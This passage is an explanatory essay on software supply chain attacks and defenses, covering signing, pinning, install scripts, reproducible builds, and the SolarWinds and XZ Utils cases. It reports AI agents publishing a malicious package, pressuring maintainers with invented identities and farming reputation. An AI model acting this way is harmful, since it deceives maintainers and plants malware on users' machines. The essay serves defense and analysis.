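# AI agents as attackers of the software supply chain, and the defenses that hold up

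## How software is delivered, and where it can be altered

A software supply chain is the set of components, tools and services used to write, build and publish a program, most of them made by people other than the program's developers. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) cites an estimate by the software company Synopsys that about 80% of a typical codebase consists of open-source components, which are code that anyone may read and reuse. Code is usually reused as packages, which are named, versioned bundles that other software can install and use. A package that a program needs in order to work is called a dependency, and dependencies have dependencies of their own. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts the dependencies of 48 open-source projects in production use in AI systems. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies,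 and following every chain of dependencies to its end gives 11,508 packages.

Anyone who alters one of those parts can run code on every machine that trusts it. People have attacked software this way for years, and in 2026 AI agents also did so or tried to. One published a malicious Python package that ran on real systems, one pressed a project's maintainer to accept malware, and others poisoned a cache of container images (ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs). When such attacks were stopped, it was by a particular control at a particular step between the author of the code and the user's machine.

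### From source code to a user's machine

A small package that formats dates might keep its source code on a hosting site such as GitHub. A stranger notices that it mishandles leap years and sends a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. A maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes and publish releases, reviews and accepts it. Everyone who uses the package now relies on the maintainer's judgement and on the security of the maintainer's account and the hosting site. If an attacker gets malicious code into the source, every later step will treat it as genuine. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way to users, cites a contractor for the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap who put in a change that redirected money to the contractor. A second reviewer could have caught it. SLSA also cites an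 attacker who broke into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious changes, which showed that the server itself needed better protection.

Users seldom receive the source code itself. An automated service called a build pipeline turns it into an artifact (any finished file that goes out to users), tests it and often publishes it. The users of the date package trust this service to build only what the maintainer accepted. An attacker who controls the build can add code that appears nowhere in the source, where even a careful reader would not find it. This happened to the software company SolarWinds in 2020. An artifact can also fail to match its source without a break-in at the build service. In SLSA's example, an attacker published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that did not come from its purported source. Provenance,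 a signed record of which source code and which build service produced an artifact, is meant to expose such mismatches.

Next the pipeline uploads the date package to a registry, a public service that stores packages and supplies them by name, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The file may then go to public mirrors or to a package proxy, an organisation's internal server that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. Kalu and Davis count two parties when a developer gives software directly to a user, three when a registry sits between them, and four when there is also a mirror or proxy. Even if a registry checks its publishers' logins carefully, those checks do not protect the file on the next server.

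An attacker at the distribution stage can swap a file after it has been reviewed, or publish a new version under a name that people already trust. The attacker who altered a tool from the company Codecov used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage that users downloaded from directly. Taking over an established package has a similar effect on a larger scale. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) lists the takeover of axios, a JavaScript package averaging 108.4 million downloads a week, as one of the biggest of the year.

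Finally, the developer of a web shop needs to format dates and names the package as a dependency. The developer trusts that the name leads to the right package, and an attacker can exploit a mistake without touching the genuine project. In typosquatting, the attacker publishes a package whose name looks like a popular one. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a package under a name that a company uses only internally, and the company's install tool fetches the public one by mistake. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites a survey that sorted 1,232 documented name-confusion attacks into 13 mechanisms. OpenSourceMalware argues that takeovers of famous packages get the attention, but most newly discovered malicious packages are look-alikes, usually with far fewer downloads.

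Sorting attacks into source, build, distribution and choice of dependency is coarse. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) summarises a much finer catalogue by Ladisa and colleagues, which lists 107 ways of attacking the open-source supply chain and was checked against 94 real incidents. Real attacks also span these categories, starting in one and doing their harm in another. The date package has dependencies too, and an attacker can try all four kinds of attack on each of them.

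### Digests, signatures and pinning

Several defenses rely on a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. pip's *Secure installs*, a documentation page for the standard Python package installer, shows two sample digests, one for the word "hello", which begins 2cf24dba, and one for "world", which begins 486ea462. Suppose a developer has recorded the digest of a file that contains "hello", and someone who controls a mirror replaces the contents with "world". The file's name, version number and length stay the same, but the installer computes a digest that begins 486ea462, which doesn't match the recorded one, so it rejects the file.

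The protection depends on where the recorded digest came from. PyPI supplies a digest with each download, and pip uses it to catch files damaged in transit. According to pip's documentation, this digest does not guard against tampering, because it comes from the same remote source as the file. A matching digest also doesn't show who made the file. A cryptographic signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved exactly this file. The producer computes the digest and signs it with a private key, and anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, whichever mirror the file came from. (Newer schemes spare the producer from guarding a key for years.) A file with a valid signature can still be harmful, because the check also succeeds if malicious code got in before signing or if a thief has the key.

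Pinning means requiring one exact version or digest of a dependency instead of whatever its name currently points to. If the web shop pins the digest of the date package, it gets the same file every time, rather than a release that a thief may have uploaded an hour ago. pip's strict mode requires a digest for every package in the installation, including dependencies of dependencies, because a single unpinned package could let bad code in. For JavaScript, Douglas (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, urges developers to keep a lock file, which lists the exact versions a project uses.

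Pinning does not protect a developer who chose a look-alike package in the first place, because they will keep receiving the attacker's file. OpenSourceMalware makes this point against the common advice to pin everything. Someone also has to update the pin now and then to get fixes, and must then decide again whom to trust.

### Code that runs during installation

According to pip's documentation, installing a package involves, by default, running arbitrary code from it, so a malicious package can act before anybody uses it, and most do. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) presents a detector that found 219 new malicious packages on PyPI, all of which PyPI's maintainers confirmed and removed. People had downloaded them 39,420 times in three months. Of these packages, 94.4% attacked during installation and another 4.2% when a program loaded them.

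The install tool for JavaScript, also called npm, long behaved similarly, running any install script in any dependency with the user's full rights. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* cites earlier measurements that only 2.2% of packages on npm have such scripts, but that installing an average package means trusting 79 packages by other people, so the scripts could still reach many machines. Two competing tools, pnpm and Bun, had already stopped running the scripts by default when the essay *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) appeared in March. npm followed in July with version 12, which runs a dependency's install scripts only with explicit permission, according to GitHub's announcement *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

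Attackers had begun to adapt before npm version 12 came out. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026) describes a campaign in early June that avoided the ordinary scripts and ran its code through a step meant for compiling packages. Version 12 blocks that step too, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). No such default can help once a program loads a malicious package and runs its code. The change is still worth having because it closes the attacker's quickest route, but this slower one remains open.

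### Why build pipelines attract thieves

Build pipelines also install dependencies, and they do so with access to many credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act as a person or a service. NSA and CISA's *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), guidance from two US government security agencies, explains that a pipeline needs so many because its tools have to identify themselves to one another and the software it delivers needs access to databases and other resources. Elastic's *Detecting CI/CD pipeline abuse with LLM-augmented analysis* says a typical pipeline can reach keys to Amazon's cloud, a token for publishing on npm, a password for a registry of container images, and a token that can change code on GitHub, all at once. In September 2025, a campaign that researchers call GhostAction targeted such credentials and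 compromised 327 GitHub users across 817 repositories.

Stolen credentials let an attack spread. According to GitHub, the attacker usually compromises one project, takes the credentials within reach, and uses them to publish malicious versions of other packages, whose users then lose their own credentials. GitHub's main advice is to keep long-lived credentials out of the pipeline. Under trusted publishing, a registry accepts releases from a named build pipeline that proves its identity with a short-lived token, so there is no stored password to steal.

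### How many malicious packages there are

GitHub, which runs npm, published 7,197 malware advisories for npm packages in 2025, 69% more than in 2024, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. Each advisory is a warning in GitHub's public database. The count therefore excludes malicious packages that nobody noticed, and it gives a package no one installed the same weight as one with millions of users.

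Other counts are far higher. By the end of March 2026, the security company Sonatype (2026) had logged 1,346,867 malicious packages since 2017, including 21,764 from the first quarter of that year. Three months later the total had passed 1.8 million. The second quarter therefore added about twenty times as many as the first, nearly all of them on npm and largely through mass uploading. This does not mean that the danger rose twentyfold, and Sonatype itself warns against judging risk by quantity. ReversingLabs, another security company, counts each package name once, however many of its versions are malicious, which is another reason not to compare these totals directly.

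### What an AI agent might change

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an account on a code-hosting site, to work through many steps towards a goal by itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats an agent's safety as depending on its prompts, tools and environment as well as its underlying model. Likewise, the credentials an attacking agent holds and the servers it can reach may matter as much as how capable its model is.

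The International AI Safety Report 2026 stated that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, in a passage quoted by TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. That is the baseline for the agent cases of 2026. An agent could differ from a human attacker in several ways, but it is an open question which of these differences, if any, occur in practice.

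Of the ways AI agents might help attackers, reducing the effort an attack takes is the easiest to argue for. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) finds that AI tools have made code much easier to produce and harder to evaluate, so plausible but poor contributions use up reviewers' time. Those contributions are mostly a nuisance, not attacks, but the same imbalance might help attackers by making it worthwhile to target projects too small to interest a human attacker.

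Most malicious packages on npm and PyPI are caught within 24 hours, according to Douglas. This is the reason for a waiting period, a rule that a new release can be installed only after it has been public for a set time. GitHub's own update service has waited three days by default since July 2026. Ordinary malware that copies itself from package to package also spreads quickly, without an agent to steer it, so the test for an agent is whether it can change its approach when a control blocks it, faster than defenders can respond.

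Persistence might matter more than speed when the target is a person. A maintainer can refuse a stranger once and expect not to be asked again. It is unclear whether an agent would keep coming back with new arguments or lose track of what it was doing. An operator can start a hundred agents as easily as one, but it is also unclear whether they would divide the work sensibly, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake that exposes them.

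Maintainers also judge strangers partly by their history, and review work more favorably when it comes from an account with years of useful contributions than from one created last week. They assume that a believable history takes a person years to build. Can an agent invent contributors whom a maintainer would believe, and does any control in use today depend on contributors being real?

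## SolarWinds, 2020: a signed update from a compromised build system

The attackers broke into SolarWinds' network and altered Orion, a product organisations use to monitor their networks, while a build server was compiling the source code. This happened after code review, so they did not have to pose as contributors or get anything past a reviewer. SolarWinds signed the altered updates and put them on its own download site like any others.

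### From break-in to discovery

SolarWinds' *Questions for the Record* (2021), the company's written answers to the US Senate, dates the earliest known intrusion to January 2019. Investigators could not rule out an earlier one because the data did not go back far enough. They also never established how the intruders got in. Guessed passwords, a deceived employee and an unknown flaw in another company's product all remained possible. The intruders then spent about nine months studying SolarWinds' internal systems and email. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code into an Orion build, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. The malicious code itself went into updates that the company released between March and June 2020.

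*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that SolarWinds hired, describes the tool that did this. The tool ran on the build server and waited for it to start compiling Orion's source code into a program that a machine can run. It then replaced one source file with a version that contained a back door, and put the original back when the build ended. The intruders never changed the repository where SolarWinds kept its source code. They also took care not to cause build errors, which would have led developers to investigate.

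SolarWinds sent warnings to about 33,000 Orion customers. In its *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the US financial regulator, it estimated that fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version. SolarWinds derived that figure from download records, though news reports often gave it as the number of organisations hacked. Some customers never installed the file. Others installed it on servers with no internet access, where the back door could not reach the intruders, so this ordinary precaution protected them even though the update's signature had not. From a sample of network data, SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the back door.

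Government counts are of similar size. In their *Joint Statement* (2021), the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA said the intruders went on to exploit fewer than ten US government agencies, and called the attackers "likely Russian in origin". The White House later counted about 100 companies and nine agencies. BNN Bloomberg's *SolarWinds says Russian group likely took data during cyber attack* reports that this total includes break-ins by other means, and that the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

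FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, discovered the attack. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that in late November 2020 the company noticed that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes, without the employee's knowledge. More than 100 people at FireEye worked on the investigation. After running out of other leads on how the intruders got in, they examined a SolarWinds server, translated the whole Orion product back into readable code, and found the back door. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

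By then about nine months had passed since the first malicious update, and the intruders had removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* mentions two earlier customer reports that may have been related. Two outside security companies helped investigate one of them, but nobody found the cause. A waiting period of a few days would not have helped. The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation.

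### What the signature did and did not show

The altered updates carried a valid SolarWinds signature. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one malicious component to 24 March 2020. The intruders did not need to steal the signing key, because the build server's output already contained the back door when SolarWinds signed it.

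A customer who checked the signature correctly learned that SolarWinds had released the file and that nobody had changed it since. The customer probably also assumed that the file was built from the code SolarWinds' developers had written and reviewed, but a signature on a finished file does not show which source code it was built from. Pinning the digest would not have helped either, since the altered update's digest would have matched on every server that received it.

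Some government customers relied on outside testing. SolarWinds had submitted earlier versions of Orion for certification under Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, but not the three versions with the back door. It told the Senate that it didn't think this testing would have found the back door, because the evaluation level it used does not probe deeply. An evaluation can also take up to a year, and by then customers have usually moved to a newer version.

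Withdrawing trust in the signature afterwards was clumsy. SolarWinds (2021) announced that its old signing certificate, which ties a key to the company, would stop being valid on 8 March. The company had to re-sign and re-release every product that depended on the certificate, and customers had to upgrade before that date.

Nobody had a way to compare the shipped file with the reviewed source. The SLSA specification later addressed part of this gap by calling for provenance from build services. A more direct check is to build the software again somewhere else and see whether the same file comes out. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and compares the results, so an intruder would have to repeat the attack in all three. Anyone can run this kind of check on open-source software, but SolarWinds customers have to trust the company's comparison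 because they don't have the source code.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. The Reproducible Builds project, which promotes the practice, says in its *July 2026 report* (2026) that the aim is to let several outside parties agree on whether someone has compromised a build.

Ordinary builds of the same source often differ for mundane reasons. The build may write the current time into the program, give it a newly generated identification number, or pack files in whatever order the disk returns them (triokurniatux, 2026). Some packages differ when built in another time zone. Reproducible Builds (2025) mentions a build tool that ordered some steps by where data happened to be stored in memory. These differences need not change what the program does, but a single different bit changes the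 digest. Developers therefore have to remove them one by one, for instance by using a fixed date and sorting the files. They also have to record which versions of the compiler and other tools they used, so that someone else can recreate the build conditions.

Suppose a project's source code does nothing but write the word "hello" to a file. The project's server builds and signs the release, and a volunteer rebuilds it from the public source on another machine. If neither machine is compromised, both files have the digest that begins 2cf24dba. If an intruder takes over the server and makes it write "world" instead, the release still has a valid signature, but its digest begins 486ea462 and no longer matches the volunteer's.

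The mismatch proves only that the two builds did different things. The intruder could have been on the volunteer's machine, or the difference could have a harmless cause. If a third builder also got 2cf24dba, that would cast suspicion on the project's server. Someone then has to compare the two files to see what differs, and the Reproducible Builds project maintains a tool called diffoscope for this.

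If the build also wrote the time of day into the file, even two uncompromised builders would produce different files. The intruder's change would then be one mismatch among many, and probably nobody would investigate it. People spend years removing harmless differences so that any remaining mismatch is worth investigating.

### How much software passes, and who checks

Debian, a large Linux distribution made mostly by volunteers, has gone furthest in making the check compulsory. It now blocks packages that fail to reproduce from entering "testing", the staging area for its next release (Borisov, 2026). Maintainers can ask for an exception if they cannot fix a package (Debian, 2026). In May 2026, triokurniatux reported that 98.29% of architecture-independent packages, which contain nothing compiled for a particular type of processor, were reproducible. That share is high, but it excludes compiled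 programs, and the SolarWinds intruders attacked during compilation.

A service called reproduce.debian.net does the checking. Reproducible Builds' *February 2026 report* (2026) describes it as a copy of rebuilderd, a program that monitors the official package collections of Linux distributions and tries to rebuild their packages. Debian previously relied on a different service, which built each package twice under varying conditions and compared the results (Reproducible Builds, 2026). That older test is good at finding stray timestamps, but it compared two test builds with each other and not with the file that users download, so a compromised official build server could have gone unnoticed. The switch, reported in January 2026, closed that gap. Debian's rule still depends on the results of one service, though, and the approach works best with several independent ones.

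Reproducibility is patchier elsewhere. IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, reached 66.7% in June, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). F-Droid, another Android collection, rebuilds apps itself when it publishes them. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had confirmed as reproducible, according to the Reproducible Builds report for July. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical, or about 78% overall. Most failures came from dependencies that were no longer available. Somebody therefore has to do the check soon after release, because it may be impossible a few years later.

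Rebuilt Python packages match the published files much less often. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, in a study from the same report, examined 12,180 popular releases on PyPI using two automated rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files. The researchers then wrote a program that uses a set of rules to ignore harmless differences. Among rebuilds with equivalent source, it could confirm that 60.2% and 78.9% matched the published package. This makes the check far more useful for PyPI, but anyone relying on it must also trust the rules. For now, a plain digest mismatch on PyPI is the normal result and is very weak evidence of an attack.

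### The compiler has to be honest too

Both builders in the "hello" example might use the same compiler. If someone has tampered with it, both builders will produce the same bad file and their digests will match.

Reading the compiler's source code may not reveal the tampering, as Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, argued in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). People usually compile a new version of a compiler with the previous version. Thompson imagined a compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see the code that does this. So whenever Thompson's compiler compiles a compiler, it also inserts that code, along with the code that does the inserting. The attacker can then delete both from the source, and each new version will still contain them. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code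 they did not create themselves, however closely they inspect its source.

David A. Wheeler developed a defense called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler with a different origin and the suspect compiler's source code. The defender first compiles that source with the second compiler. The resulting compiler should behave exactly as the source specifies, but its bytes differ from the suspect's because the two compilers translate code differently. The defender then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again.

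If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, it and the new compiler are translations of the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input. If the suspect's makers originally built it by compiling that source with itself, the file from the second step should be bit-for-bit identical to the suspect. A backdoor in the suspect would show up as a difference, because the new compiler was built without the suspect and could not have inherited the backdoor.

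Wheeler applied the method to real compilers, including the widely used GCC. The second compiler can have flaws as long as it lacks a matching trick, so an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways to avoid detection. Compiling the compiler must also be reproducible, or the final comparison is meaningless. As with packages, a mismatch should be investigated, but it doesn't by itself prove an attack.

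### When the source itself is bad

Rebuilders also depend on whoever gives them the source. Debian's service starts from a source package, which someone prepared from the original project's code and may have altered. Lucas Nussbaum's service Debaudit, announced in a project report that longform.social reposted, checks whether the source package is faithful to that code. Neither check shows whether the original code is harmless. If the source contains a malicious change, every honest builder will reproduce it and all the digests will match, so rebuilding alone offers no protection against a maintainer who abuses a project's trust, as one did at XZ Utils in 2024.

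## XZ Utils, 2024: a contributor who earned trust and abused it

XZ Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. In February 2024 his co-maintainer, who went by the name Jia Tan, published a version with a backdoor.

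The back door would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in. It targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH so that it loaded part of XZ Utils, which it doesn't otherwise need. Unlike the SolarWinds intruders, Jia Tan didn't have to break into anything, because Collin had handed over the authority to publish releases.

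### Two years of useful work

Jia Tan sent a small first patch in October 2021. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, considers that patch and those that soon followed harmless, even in hindsight. Jia Tan went on to fix bugs, review other people's code, answer questions and announce releases. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects.

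In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the history of XZ Utils and found that Jia Tan contributed mainly documentation and translations. The translations covered so many languages that they suspect Jia Tan used automatic translation or copied from other projects. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious.

In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Jia Tan's patches had not been merged, although Collin had already accepted four. In May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether a related project was still maintained. Collin apologized for being slow, and in June he explained that he had long-term mental health problems and XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it but "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over one of his projects. By the end of June Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a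 co-maintainer.

Many of the email addresses behind this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, an observation Cox credits to the journalist Brian Krebs. Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. This is a strong inference, but Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between Jia Tan and the other accounts. It is harder to say how much the pressure mattered. Collin had already written in May, before the harshest messages, that Jia Tan might get a bigger role, so Jia Tan's useful work might have been enough on its own.

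Jia Tan could change the code directly by December 2022 and published a release in March 2023. Jia Tan had also set up, and therefore owned, the project's new home on GitHub. Other organizations then relied on Collin's decision to trust Jia Tan. Google's OSS-Fuzz service automatically tests open-source software for errors, and in July 2023 Jia Tan asked Google to leave out of its tests a feature of XZ Utils that the back door later relied on. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that a bot labeled the request ready to accept because it came from a listed maintainer with a history of contributions. Google's project accepted it soon afterwards.

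### Thirty-three days in public

Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, the first with the back door, on 24 February 2024. Debian added it to its development version two days later, and Jia Tan emailed a Fedora packager to get it included there too.

Automated testing came close to exposing the attack. In early March a tool that looks for memory errors began reporting problems with XZ Utils on Red Hat's distributions. The warning was real, but the maintainer expected to explain it was the attacker, Jia Tan, who gave a misleading explanation and on 9 March released version 5.6.1 with an altered back door. Later that month someone using the name Hans Jansen, backed by other unknown accounts, urged Debian to adopt the new version, which it did on 27 March.

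Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, exposed the back door on 29 March 2024. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing that logins on his Debian machines used a lot of processor time. A login attempt that should have failed in 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and at first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, but then found the problem in the project's own releases. He had warned the distributions privately the day before he told the public, 33 days after the first bad release.

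Freund was not looking for an attack and did not consider himself a security researcher. The distributions quickly withdrew the bad versions, which had mostly reached only pre-release systems. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the back door. A three-day waiting period, like the default in GitHub's update service, would have ended a month before Freund found the back door, but the far slower release cycles of stable Linux versions protected their users.

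Jia Tan's real identity remained unknown. Fortune (2024) judged two weeks after the discovery that a state had probably sponsored the operation.

### Why the existing controls did not apply

Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirmed in *xz backdoor* (2024) that Jia Tan created and signed both bad releases. Fedora's package had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023, according to a mailing-list message by Björn Persson. Anyone who checked the signature would have learned, correctly, that an authorized maintainer had released the file. Stronger login security would not have helped either, because nobody had stolen an account. Unlike SolarWinds, which had signed a file without knowing what was in it, Jia Tan knew what the releases contained.

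The release archive that Jia Tan signed also differed from the public source. A release archive is a compressed bundle of source code that a maintainer prepares and uploads, and Linux distributions often build programs from it instead of from the project's public repository. Most of the back door was in the repository, disguised as test data, but the small part that activated it was only in the archive. People who read the repository could not see that part, and programs built from the repository did not contain a working back door.

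Release archives normally differ from the repository because maintainers add generated files, which let other people build the program with fewer tools. One generated file in a later, clean release of XZ Utils has more than 26,000 lines. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen concludes that a careful packager could not reasonably have spotted the malicious addition. A participant on Debian's mailing list, who usually compared archives with the repository and had assumed that other packagers had tools for it, thought an automatic check might have kept the bad version out. Kekäläinen is probably right about people reading the files by eye, but that doesn't settle what an automatic check could do.

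The same gap exists in many other projects. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive that the code-hosting site generates automatically from the repository. The researchers could not establish where the code for another 9 came from.

### Building only from the public source

Requiring distributions to build from the public repository would have stopped this attack as Jia Tan carried it out, because the part that activated the backdoor was never in that repository. False identities would not help an attacker evade this requirement, because it restricts which files a distribution may use, regardless of who made them.

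Critics doubt that the rule would have stopped an attacker who knew about it. In Debian's *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a mailing-list discussion, Vincent Bernat argued that the attacker would then have put the missing part in the repository too. The reply was that more developers build and test from the repository, so somebody might have noticed. That is plausible for a busy project, but XZ Utils was not busy. The disguised test data was publicly visible for a month, and nobody objected. Kekäläinen points out that it was added without review or any test that used it, which only another XZ developer would have found odd. The rule removes a good place to hide malicious code, but somebody still has to read what is in the repository.

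Some distributions cannot follow the rule for every package. NixOS, another Linux distribution, has to build XZ Utils from the maintainer's archive because the tools that would generate the archive's extra files need XZ Utils to build. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building the program again later from the public source and comparing the two results. Harmless extra files would raise too many false alarms if the sources were compared directly, but they should not change the finished program.

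Malka built version 5.6.1 from both the archive and the public source and compared the results. At first they were identical, because the back door activated only in builds for the kinds of distribution it targeted, and NixOS was not one of them. When he imitated those conditions, the archive produced a 258-kilobyte library and the public source a 210-kilobyte one. The comparison can therefore catch this kind of attack, but only if the builds meet the conditions the attacker targeted, as normal Debian and Fedora builds would have.

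The database project PostgreSQL closes the gap earlier by making the archive itself reproducible from the public source. This is cleaner, but each project's maintainers have to adopt it.

### Approval by a second person

Under two-person approval, no one can change a project's code alone. Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), who led two foundations that support open-source projects, recommended in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* that a second developer review every change where possible, even one from a maintainer. XZ Utils had difficulty finding a second developer because it had one maintainer and about ten active people in its chat channel. Jia Tan eventually became its second maintainer.

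Requiring Collin to approve everything Jia Tan did, including releases, would have made this attack much harder but might not have stopped it. Collin might have asked what the new test files were for. But four days after the first bad release, a change containing a tiny typo disabled a security feature, and the project's records list Collin as the person who committed it. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo, though Jia Tan may have forged his name. A second reviewer who trusts the first and is short of time can miss a lot. The rule would have had to cover releases because Jia Tan assembled the release archive separately, so approving changes to the repository would not have covered it.

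One person using several false identities could also satisfy the rule by controlling two accounts with review rights and approving their own changes, a threat that SLSA's source requirements name. A second approval therefore adds protection only if the project has some reason to believe that a different person gave it. XZ Utils already had a second suspicious contributor account, Hans Jansen, which was used in 2023 to supply code that the back door later relied on and in 2024 to promote the bad release. Przymus and Durieux say it remains unclear whether that code was a genuine improvement.

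### Funding and knowing who people are

Lins and colleagues argue that paid maintainers would have more time for reviews, be less likely to hand sensitive tasks to people they can't fully trust, and cost more to bribe. Collin had described XZ as an unpaid hobby he had too little time for, so money might have eased the pressure that the other accounts exploited. But he said his health was the main reason he lacked time, and maintainers of well-funded projects still want new contributors. Funding makes other controls more practical, such as having a second person review changes, but funding alone would not have shown Collin that Jia Tan was dishonest.

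Checks on contributors range from a glance at an account's history to an identity document, and the weaker ones would have done little here. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* dates the Jia Tan persona to January 2021. By the time Collin let it change the code directly, it was nearly two years old and had a long record of real work. Przymus and Durieux found some behavior that looks suspicious in retrospect, such as rapid changes in expertise, but concluded that an enthusiastic honest contributor often looks the same. Endorsements from other users do more harm than good if the contributor can write them under other names. But a quick search for Kumar and Ens might have shown Collin that these accounts, which were demanding a new maintainer, had almost no history.

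Ginn and Arasaratnam describe an attempt that failed. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, received a series of similar emails under different names, asking it to make the sender a maintainer of a popular project. It refused. But whoever sent the emails had contributed little to the project, while Jia Tan had contributed a great deal to XZ Utils, so the refusal is only weak evidence that the same caution would have kept Jia Tan out.

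The foundations also suggest asking whether anyone has seen a maintainer in working-group meetings or met them at an event. Debian goes further, according to Lins and colleagues, by having existing maintainers meet a new package maintainer and check proof of identity before it accepts that person's key. Extra email accounts would not have satisfied a similar rule at XZ Utils. Whoever was behind Jia Tan would have had to send a real person with convincing identity documents or give up. But Lins and colleagues warn that attackers can steal identities, or bribe or threaten people into lending them. Public identification can also endanger developers of privacy tools in countries that oppose their work.

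### Does AI make patience cheap?

Przymus and Durieux give the best-grounded argument that building a believable history will take less human work. Jia Tan gained standing largely by doing chores, and already used a grammar checker and apparently translation software to find and do them. The researchers expect language models to automate more of this work at a lower cost, including contributions made to build false credibility. AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the argument no longer applies only to translations and typos. Agents can also supply the accounts that complain to a maintainer. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent invented identities to pressure a maintainer.

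Techzine warns that volunteers exhausted by AI-generated pull requests might accept malicious ones. In 2022, ordinary emails from a few accounts were enough to add to the strain on Collin, who was already exhausted.

There are early signs that AI agents are building reputations. CSO Online (2026) reported in February that an AI agent was targeting open-source maintainers as part of "reputation farming". In June, Martin Kolman, who works on Fedora's installer, likened an episode involving an AI agent to the preparatory phase of the XZ attack, according to the blog Herm-an's Workshop (2026). The comparison is reason to look closely but weak evidence of an attack, because an honest contributor's first months look much like Jia Tan's.

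The opposing argument is that contributions are only part of what makes people trust a stranger. Lins and colleagues write that security mostly works by making an attack require more resources than it is worth, and that becoming a maintainer should take more than a large supply of effort. An agent can write patches continuously, but it cannot show identification in person or build a two-year history in less than two years. However, an operator with many agents can build many histories at once, so the wait protects a project less than it did when each history also took up a person's working time.

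Faking a video call takes an attacker some effort, but a call doesn't prove who is on the other end. In spring 2026 attackers deceived the maintainer of the JavaScript package axios with a staged online meeting, during which he installed malware that stole his credentials. *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026) quotes the maintainer's account of how professional and well coordinated the scheme was. A scheme like that takes preparation for each victim, and attackers were willing to do it for a package as popular as axios.

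Meeting in person is probably the strongest of these checks against someone running hundreds of fake contributors. It is weaker against an organization that can afford to send somebody, and Lins and colleagues suspect that a sophisticated group with stable funding was behind Jia Tan.

Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated contributions to the tool that made them instead of to a person, so that nobody builds a reputation from them. This would work well for contributors who admit to using a tool. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) propose that defenders also use agents, to examine public information about newcomers and monitor their changes for anything suspicious, but they report no test of this. Such an agent would probably have flagged Kumar and Ens, who had almost no public history, but Jia Tan would have been much harder to flag because that account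 had contributed hundreds of useful patches.

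## Sigstore and SLSA: showing who published a package and where it was built

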